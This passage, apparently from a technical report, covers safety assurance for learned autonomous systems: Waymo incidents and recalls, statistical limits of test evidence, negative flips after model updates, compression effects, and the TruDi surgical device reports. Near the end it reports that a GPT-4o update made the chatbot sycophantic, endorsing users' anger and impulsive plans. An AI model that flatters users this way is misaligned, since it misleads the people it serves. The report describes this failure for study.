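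The power outage also hampered recovery. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. Some of Waymo's facilities also lost power. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that cellular networks went down too, though in its account Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections. Some stalled cars blocked other Waymo cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

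Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that proceeds without sending a request must recognise the officer. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that Waymo's November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes also covered manually controlled intersections. Nothing links that defect to the change made after the blackout, but it is a good reason to test the change at manually controlled intersections.

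A stopped car does not stay safe indefinitely either. In July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). On 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm it was tracking, but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere before the service paused, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

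Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The city similarly asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. The state has so far asked for less. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, then approved its expansion in August 2026. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, but staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because another department is responsible for road safety.

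The warehouse has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a fire starts, smoke will make every camera image unfamiliar, and a monitor working as designed will stop all the vehicles within seconds, some of them in aisles that people need as escape routes. The developers could forbid stops in front of exits, give each vehicle a release that lets a person push it aside, and hold a drill in which the whole fleet stops at once.

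## How much test evidence a safety claim needs

Suppose the warehouse detector finds all 10,000 people in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, since a detector that misses one person in 20,000 would get the same perfect result about 61 percent of the time. The miss rate that developers can claim depends on how many people are in the test, and demonstrating the rates that safety standards require takes a very large number of them.

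### The rule of three

If a detector misses each person independently with probability p, it finds all of n people with probability (1 − p)^n. When it misses no one, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 people without a miss, the bound is 0.03 percent. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two misses raise it to about 6.3/n.

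The rule also applies to hours of operation. To claim fewer than one failure in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure. One unit would take about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand units running at once would take about 342 years.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 percent confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that, if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 percent. Claiming a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound would also require a judgement of how plausible each rate was before the test.

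Less demanding targets can be feasible to test. If the warehouse vehicle is allowed one dangerous failure per million hours, the developers need three million failure-free hours. 500 vehicles, each running 6,000 hours a year, would complete them in one year.

### The limits of testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they began this work because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour or per cycle. In their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they argued that engineers may be able to build such a system but cannot demonstrate that they have done so. They also showed that if an assessor starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, treating every rate as equally plausible, the chance of the system surviving another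 s hours after t hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore only one half.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion and rejected two ways around it. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix bugs, but these also need too much testing. The second is to run separately written programs side by side. Engineers cannot assume that the programs fail independently, just as they cannot with two detectors that look for people, and confirming a very low rate of joint failure would take billions of hours of testing.

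Both papers discussed conventional software, for which engineers can also use evidence from design reviews and proofs. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of the established methods can't be used for machine learning, so a learned component depends even more on operational testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

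### 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. RAND counted 32,719 US road deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the 275 million miles reported in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

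A car with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 9 percent chance of none. Showing that 20 percent improvement would take about 5 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate.

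### Robotaxi mileage

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with police records for human drivers, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive. The approximate counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it published.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
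|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. Even for the rarest outcome, three crashes would give a 95 percent upper bound of about eight, far below 58. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over this distance, so a single death would leave the comparison of deaths undecided. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and does not report them separately. The difference is also not significant for some types of crash, such as head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, where Waymo reports 9 against an expected 13.

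The crash counts come from reports that US law requires, but Waymo performed the analysis itself. The IIHS, the insurers' research institute, did an outside check covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to police than human drivers did, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers. The institute could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not have to disclose their driverless mileage.

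Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study done with the insurer Swiss Re that used newer cars as the benchmark and still found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. This answers the point about old cars fairly well, but not the one about distracted drivers. Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who commented on the San Francisco blackout, also objects in the Infobae article that aggregate figures can understate unusual situations and minor incidents. The closed-lane events of 2026 support his point, since they caused no reported injuries and would not appear in the table.

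Waymo's comparison is strong evidence that its service has caused fewer injuries than average human driving on the same city streets. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. It also combines every software release since the service began, so it cannot establish the crash rate of the current release.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior probability for each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities with the test results. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors often choose a prior distribution for mathematical convenience and can't justify its exact shape. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that shape.

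Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less, such as "I am 80 percent sure that the miss rate is at most one in 100,000." It then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. For the claim that the failure rate is at most p, after n trials without failure, the guaranteed confidence is:

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

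Here ε is a stricter target than p, and θ is the assessor's confidence before the test that the system meets ε. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. A system just above p violates the claim but is more likely to pass the test than any worse system.

Suppose the developers want to claim that the detector misses at most one person in 10,000, and set ε to one in 100,000. If θ is 80 percent, they need about 17,300 encounters without a miss to reach 95 percent confidence, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If θ is only 50 percent, they need about 32,700. If θ is already 95 percent, they need none, because the prior judgement alone gives them that confidence.

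The method cannot make an extreme target practical. For one failure in a billion hours, with ε ten times stricter and θ at 90 percent, engineers would still need about 95,000 years of failure-free operation. The evidence for θ must also come from outside the method. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops a vehicle, could provide it, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A high score on the developers' own test images is much weaker evidence, since those images may have the same gaps and shortcuts as the training data.

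### When the count is void

These formulas assume that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations the system will meet in use. Suppose the detector finds all 30,000 people in a test on the day shift, which gives an upper bound of 0.01 percent on its miss rate. Nobody crouched during the test, but in use 2 percent of people are crouching, and the detector misses 30 percent of them. The true miss rate is then at least 0.6 percent, sixty times the bound.

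Counting frames instead of people also makes the bound too low, because frames of the same person are not independent. If 30,000 frames show only 500 people, n is closer to 500 and the bound is 0.6 percent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic.

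Developers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when people try to use them cautiously. In the warehouse, four logged "detector errors" could be four needless stops or four people in danger.

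Evidence from different conditions can still have some value if the assessor has reason to think the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving. Adverse scenarios fall from 14 to 9 percent of all scenarios, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. The example would not justify a move from summer to winter, because the assessor would have no reason to expect easier conditions.

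### Replacing a system with a better one

The calculations so far also assume a fixed failure rate, but a software update may change that rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires testing on the same software version the claim covers. Developers would like to add the old version's test record to the new one's, especially if they have good reason to think the new version is better.

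Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much an old system's record counts as evidence about its replacement. They assumed that both systems have the same requirements and operating environment, and that the assessor has a stated confidence that the new one is no worse. Suppose the old system is known to fail on one demand in 1,000 and that confidence is 90 percent. With no tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is about 10 percent, because the assessor leaves a 10 percent chance that it is worse, and a worse system could fail on every demand.

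Tests of the new system quickly improve this figure. In another example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and c is again 90 percent. The worst-case expected failure rate is about 0.5 percent after 10 successful tests of the new system and 0.104 percent after 1,000. It never falls below 0.1 percent, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor's beliefs allow for both systems failing at exactly that rate.

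Littlewood and colleagues found that the limit disappears if the assessor assigns some probability to the old system being perfect. That may be reasonable for a simple protection system in a nuclear plant, but hardly for a person detector, which will always make some errors. A detailed probability distribution for the old system's failure rate can also lower the limit, and certainty that the new system is no worse than the old one removes it.

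Even with that certainty, using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is not safe. In one of the paper's examples, the correct worst-case estimate after 100,000 successful tests is about 26 failures per million demands, but reusing the old distribution would give about 9. The old distribution includes some very high failure rates, which a few successful tests rule out. But if the old system had such a rate, the new one might have a moderately high rate, which takes many more tests to rule out.

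Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, consider an assessor who has confidence φ that a new version of the vehicle is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's failure rate. Adding an independent laser scanner that can also stop the vehicle might justify a high φ, because the new version should fail only where the old one would also have failed. A high φ is harder to justify after retraining the detector, since the new network can miss people the old one found. Even with unlimited safe operation of the old version, the guaranteed confidence in an untested new version is only φ, so the old record cannot replace evidence that the change was an improvement.

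### A fleet updated every four weeks

Suppose 200 warehouse vehicles each run 16 hours a day, and the supplier updates the detector every four weeks. Each version accumulates 89,600 hours before the next replaces it. The developers want 95 percent confidence that the detector has at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Under the rule of three, that takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 94 days, so the supplier would release three updates before the test was complete.

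Suppose φ is 90 percent for each update and the old version has an unlimited record of safe operation. If each hour counts as one trial and ε is one failure in a million hours, the new version needs about 83,000 failure-free hours to raise the guaranteed confidence from 90 to 95 percent. The fleet reaches that total after 26 days, two days before the next update returns the confidence to 90 percent. This is the best case, because no real version has an unlimited record.

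Adding together the hours from ten versions would lower the bound on the failure rate tenfold, but the bound would apply to the average over all ten. If nine versions were very safe and the tenth was not, the average could still look good for weeks after the tenth went into service.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles from April through June 2026. If the company updated its software every four weeks, each version would drive about 15 million miles. At the crash rates Waymo uses as its benchmark for human drivers, that distance would produce about 58 injury crashes and 3 crashes with a serious injury or death. At the national rate, it would produce 0.2 deaths. One version's record could therefore be enough to show an improvement in injury crashes, but barely enough for serious crashes, and we could learn almost nothing from it about deaths. The missing evidence has to come from the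 separate evaluation that the company says it does on each release before deployment.

### Ways to need fewer hours

Simulation can cover far more miles than road tests. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles and 20 million real ones. The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results can raise an assessor's prior confidence θ, but developers should not add simulated miles to real ones in the rule of three, because more simulated miles do not reduce the chance that the simulator omits a condition that matters.

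Accelerated testing makes rare, dangerous situations more common in the test, then weights the results by how often those situations occur in ordinary operation. Suppose one in 10,000 people the detector encounters is kneeling in the dark. The developers stage 3,000 such encounters, and the detector finds everyone, so its miss rate in that situation is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Multiplied by 1 in 10,000, that adds at most one in ten million to the overall miss rate. Ordinary operation would take about 30 million encounters to produce the same 3,000 cases.

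This greatly reduces the testing needed, and it is probably the best of these methods for known hazards. But if kneeling in the dark is ten times as common as the developers think, its contribution could be ten times as large. The staged tests also don't change the bound for other encounters, so the method works well only when failures are concentrated in situations the developers have listed.

Near misses are more frequent than collisions, so developers can measure their rate sooner. If the vehicles have one near miss per 1,000 hours and one collision per 1,000 near misses, the collision rate is one per million hours. But the ratio of collisions to near misses is hard to establish, and an update can change it. For example, a new version that brakes earlier for people it detects, but fails to detect kneeling people more often, could halve the number of near misses while causing more collisions.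 Zhao and colleagues similarly reject the use of falling rates of driver takeovers in test cars as direct evidence of safety.

Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after braking does not establish that the braking was necessary, so analysts also have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually with a simulation. The most dangerous near misses may not appear in the vehicle's log. If the detector misses a worker who steps aside just in time, it records an empty aisle, so the developers need a separate sensor or a human observer to count such cases.

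## Updates that change validated behaviour

Suppose the warehouse vehicles keep braking for pallets wrapped in silver film, and the supplier retrains the detector with 500 pictures of them. The vehicles stop braking for the pallets, but they also stop braking for some crouching workers whom the validated version detected. This is behaviour drift, because the supplier has changed the validated version. In hand-written software, a reviewer can often trace which functions a change will affect. A trained network is not divided into separate functions in this way, because it uses the same weights for nearly every image.

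### Why a small correction spreads

Even a detector with only two weights can show the problem. It rates each image region on how much the outline resembles a person and how shiny the region is, then adds 0.8 times the first rating to 0.3 times the second. A wrapped pallet rated 0.4 and 1 scores 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62, so the vehicle brakes needlessly. A crouching worker in a jacket with reflective trim, rated 0.5 and 0.4, scores 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52, so the vehicle brakes as it should.

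Training on the pallet lowers each weight in proportion to the pallet's rating, say by 0.06 and 0.15. The pallet's score falls to about 0.45, which corrects the false alarm. The worker's score also falls, to 0.43, and the vehicle no longer brakes for the worker, even though the correction used no pictures of workers. A real network has millions of weights, and each training step changes nearly all of them.

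Retraining from scratch also introduces a new random seed, which can change individual answers even if the data stay the same. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of an image classifier trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the test images.

Developers can continue training the old network instead of starting again, but it may then get worse at tasks it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to single digits, then trained it only on adding two. It soon got most of the earlier sums wrong, because nothing in the new training penalised those errors. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This protects performance only on the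 tasks that the old examples cover, and it isn't possible if the supplier has deleted the old footage or bought the original network from a firm that keeps its data private.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the supplier tests both versions on the same 10,000 cases. The old version gets 9,500 right and the new one 9,600, so the new one looks better. Comparing the results case by case gives more detail:

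| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 300 old errors and introduces 200 new ones. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong, here 200/10,000, or 2 percent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, divides instead by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 200/9,500, or 2.1 percent. The difference is small here but grows as the old version's accuracy falls, so reports should state which definition they use.

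The two accuracy figures determine only the totals in the table, so the number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 400. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that, for compressed models in general, average accuracy cannot guarantee stable answers in individual cases.

The flips also show whether an improvement is more than chance. McNemar's test, a standard check, squares the difference between the two kinds of flip and divides by their sum. Here that gives 100²/500 = 20, far above the usual cut-off of 3.84, so the new version is more accurate on cases like these.

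An update that corrects 300 errors and introduces 200 new ones can still make people less safe, because some errors are more harmful than others. The 300 corrected cases might involve people twelve metres away, whom the vehicle would have detected a moment later anyway, while the 200 new errors might involve people kneeling two metres ahead. Workers also adapt to the version they know. Someone who has seen the vehicle stop for crouching colleagues every day for a year may no longer step aside. However, a rule against any negative flip would leave the old version's 300 errors uncorrected, so an assessor has to weigh the harm from the new errors against the harm from the old ones.

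Updates that greatly improve accuracy still bring negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues measured a negative flip rate of about 3 percent when ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, an early and much less accurate image classifier. In another test, a larger network reduced the error rate from 30.24 to 25.85 percent, with a negative flip rate of 4.89 percent. It therefore corrected about 9.3 percent of cases, and introduced roughly one new error for every two it corrected. Even two classifiers of plants and animals fine-tuned from the same pretrained network had a negative flip rate of 7.77 percent.

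These rates are high partly because the networks made many errors. If the errors of two versions were independent, the expected rate would be the old version's accuracy times the new version's error rate. In the warehouse example that is 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8 percent, and the actual 2 percent is about half of that. The ImageNet percentages do not predict the rate for a person detector.

Developers who check only the cases that look doubtful before an update will miss some flips. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate them from the rest. The more recent study of language models looked for signals of regression across version updates and, as its title states, found none that worked universally.

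### Compression

Suppliers often compress a network so that it runs faster or fits on a cheaper processor. Quantization, the most common method, stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so a weight of 0.137 might become 0.15. This changes nearly every weight slightly, even though nobody has retrained the network.

Researchers noticed some years ago that a compressed network's accuracy can hide these changes. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) recounts earlier work by Dutta and colleagues, who found that accuracy can stay the same even when many answers flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. It also describes a study in which 4-bit compression did the most damage to answers that the full model already had low confidence in.

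*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined language models that judge which of two answers is better. Compressing one model to 4 bits changed 6.37 percent of its decisions but raised its accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, because 94 decisions went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right. A smaller model from the same family changed 37.6 percent of its decisions.

Compression is more likely to flip a decision when the margin, the gap between the scores of the two options, is small. If compression adds a random error with standard deviation σ to a margin m, the chance of a flip is about Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For the warehouse detector, the margin is the distance between a person's score and the threshold of 0.5. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.02, about 31 percent of the people who scored 0.51 would fall below the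 threshold, compared with 2.3 percent of those who scored 0.54 and fewer than one in a million of those who scored 0.60. The people it newly missed would therefore mostly be those who were already hard to detect, such as those half hidden by a pallet.

In *The Vulnerability Window*, measured flip rates for six models that score answers stayed close to this formula. The errors in a camera network are less certain to behave like random noise. They might instead lower the scores of dark images together, which would endanger one group of workers more than the formula predicts.

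Scores can also shift without changing any answers. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed a model that answers questions about pictures. Only 265 of its 9,000 answers changed, but compression could move the scores towards those the model gives when shown an average image instead of the real one. If the detection score for a worker drops from 0.90 to 0.55, the vehicle still brakes and passes the test, but with most of the margin gone, a little dust on the lens might make it miss the worker.

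An update can change the kinds of errors a model makes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that one compressed programming model produced fewer wrong answers but more invalid ones, although its final accuracy changed little. If an update to the warehouse vehicle replaced some false alarms with an equal number of failures to detect people, the total number of errors would stay the same but the vehicle would be more dangerous.

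The choice of conversion tool can also change a model's answers. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that copies of image classifiers converted to 8-bit arithmetic by different tools, for use on devices, disagreed on individual images. With one of these tools, restoring full precision throughout reversed between 95.7 and 99.5 percent of the changed answers in four networks, so rounding caused nearly all of the changes, though no single type of operation caused most of them.

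When the researchers restored full precision to just one type of operation, they sometimes changed answers that compression had not affected. In one network, this changed the answers for about half of those images, because the rest of the network still used scales chosen for the rounded version.

### Components that depend on each other's errors

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the same problem in whole systems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It applies this principle to a model's inputs, training settings, thresholds and choice of data, and warns that improving one component can make the whole system worse.

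Suppose a vehicle's camera underestimates distances by 10 percent, so it reports a person 5 metres away as 4.5 metres away. A second learned component, which decides when to brake, was trained on these reports and learned to correct them by dividing by 0.9. The supplier then fixes the camera. It now reports 5 metres, the braking component converts this to about 5.6 metres, and the vehicle brakes too late. Each component passes its own test, because the camera's distances are now right and the braking component hasn't changed.

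Sculley and colleagues noted a similar risk when a system combines several models. Suppose a vehicle has two person detectors and brakes if either one detects somebody. Each misses 100 of 10,000 people, including 10 whom both miss. An update reduces the first detector's misses to 60, but the second detector also misses 30 of those 60. The first detector now misses 40 percent fewer people, but the vehicle fails to brake for 30 people instead of 10.

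They also warned about "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. For example, a warehouse manager might connect an automatic door to the detector's scores and set it to stay open when the score is above 0.3. If an update lowered all the scores and the vehicle's threshold to match, the vehicle would behave as before, but the door could close on someone. The supplier would have no reason to test the door because it wouldn't know the door used the scores.

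### Waymo's school-bus release

According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the defect behind its school-bus recall of December 2025 first appeared in the software release of 20 August 2025, which used a new method to predict what other road users intended to do. The cars already had features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the way, and the car then set off to clear the path while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

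The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo later identified this as the first known event caused by the defect. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date, in which a car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front near students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about that incident.

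Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in cars passing stopped school buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company linked the defect to no collisions and to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA estimated that the cars drove about two million miles a week, so the fleet probably drove around 14 million miles between the broad release and the start of the repair.

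People outside Waymo had difficulty telling which software its cars were running. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), dated 20 November, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the school district that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have had the update, because installation finished only on 17 November. A week later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had developed or implemented a fix and whether it would file a recall.

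Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In early December the school district provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the district had counted 24.

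One of the later incidents involved a human error. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus picking up students and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The software had stopped the car correctly, so the incident is weak evidence against the November fix and better evidence that the validated system includes the remote workers, whose error rate needs testing too.

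The safety specialist Philip Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos, because many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down before passing a bus. If so, there was at least one other cause, and a fix for cars that set off too early would not have removed it. Koopman wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it could prove that the cars handled them safely. Waymo declined the district's request to stop driving during school runs.

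On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reported that Waymo also said it would answer the regulator's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for such software.

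The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. Only about nine weeks passed between the broad release and the end of the repair, compared with almost a year since. If there were 15 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the 36 school weeks that followed, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. Outsiders cannot make this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

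A remedy for passing stopped school buses should end the behaviour, and NHTSA's statement is good evidence that the November update did not. Waymo's reply is consistent with a later improvement, but a lack of citations since March does not establish that the cars have stopped passing stopped buses, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and schools close in summer.

### Reports before and after an update to TruDi

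TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to the February 2026 Reuters special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly because the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

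Two patients who had strokes after an artery was damaged have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. It denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the suits' claims.

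Reports rose from about 2.7 a year to about 25, but if surgeons were also using TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would be almost unchanged. Publicity about AI or lawsuits might also have prompted more reports. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about a single incident, many reports lack detail, and the agency warns that reports alone cannot establish blame. The increase is a good reason to investigate whether the update caused the injuries, but it is not enough to conclude that it did.

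A better comparison would account for how many operations used each software version. If the system kept recordings of its sensor data, investigators could also run the old and new software on the same operations and compare the positions each calculated with the patients' scans. A large error that appeared only in the new version would be much stronger evidence than any count of reports.

### Regression suites and the GPT-4o update

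Developers can make such comparisons before release with a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that they run on every version. For the warehouse detector, it might contain ordinary images, every past incident, and staged scenes for each known hazard. The supplier should compare the results case by case and set stricter limits where a miss would do more harm. For example, one negative flip on a crouching worker within three metres could block a release, while a few flips on people fifteen metres away might be acceptable.

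The suite should test the compressed network on the vehicle's own processor and record scores as well as answers, to reveal shrinking margins. It should also test the network together with the rest of the vehicle. A suite of still images would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus defect, which arose when new predictions interacted with an existing rule for moving off.

An update can also make a model less robust without making it less accurate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the old model correctly classified a deliberately altered input and the new one does not. A test suite containing only unaltered images cannot detect these failures.

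A test suite also cannot detect a change in behaviour that nobody thought to measure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had become so agreeable that it endorsed users' anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its offline tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

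The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. The developers faced the same decision as in the warehouse detector case, although a chatbot isn't a safety component in the same sense. Their test scores were good, but they had an informal warning about a problem they hadn't measured. That warning would have justified delaying the update while they wrote a test for the problem.

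### Training that preserves correct answers

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Focal distillation, a method from Yan and colleagues, adds a penalty when the new network's outputs differ from the old network's. The penalty has a weight of 1 for every training image, plus 5 more for images that the old network got right. Training therefore pushes the new network more strongly to keep the old network's correct answers than to copy its mistakes.

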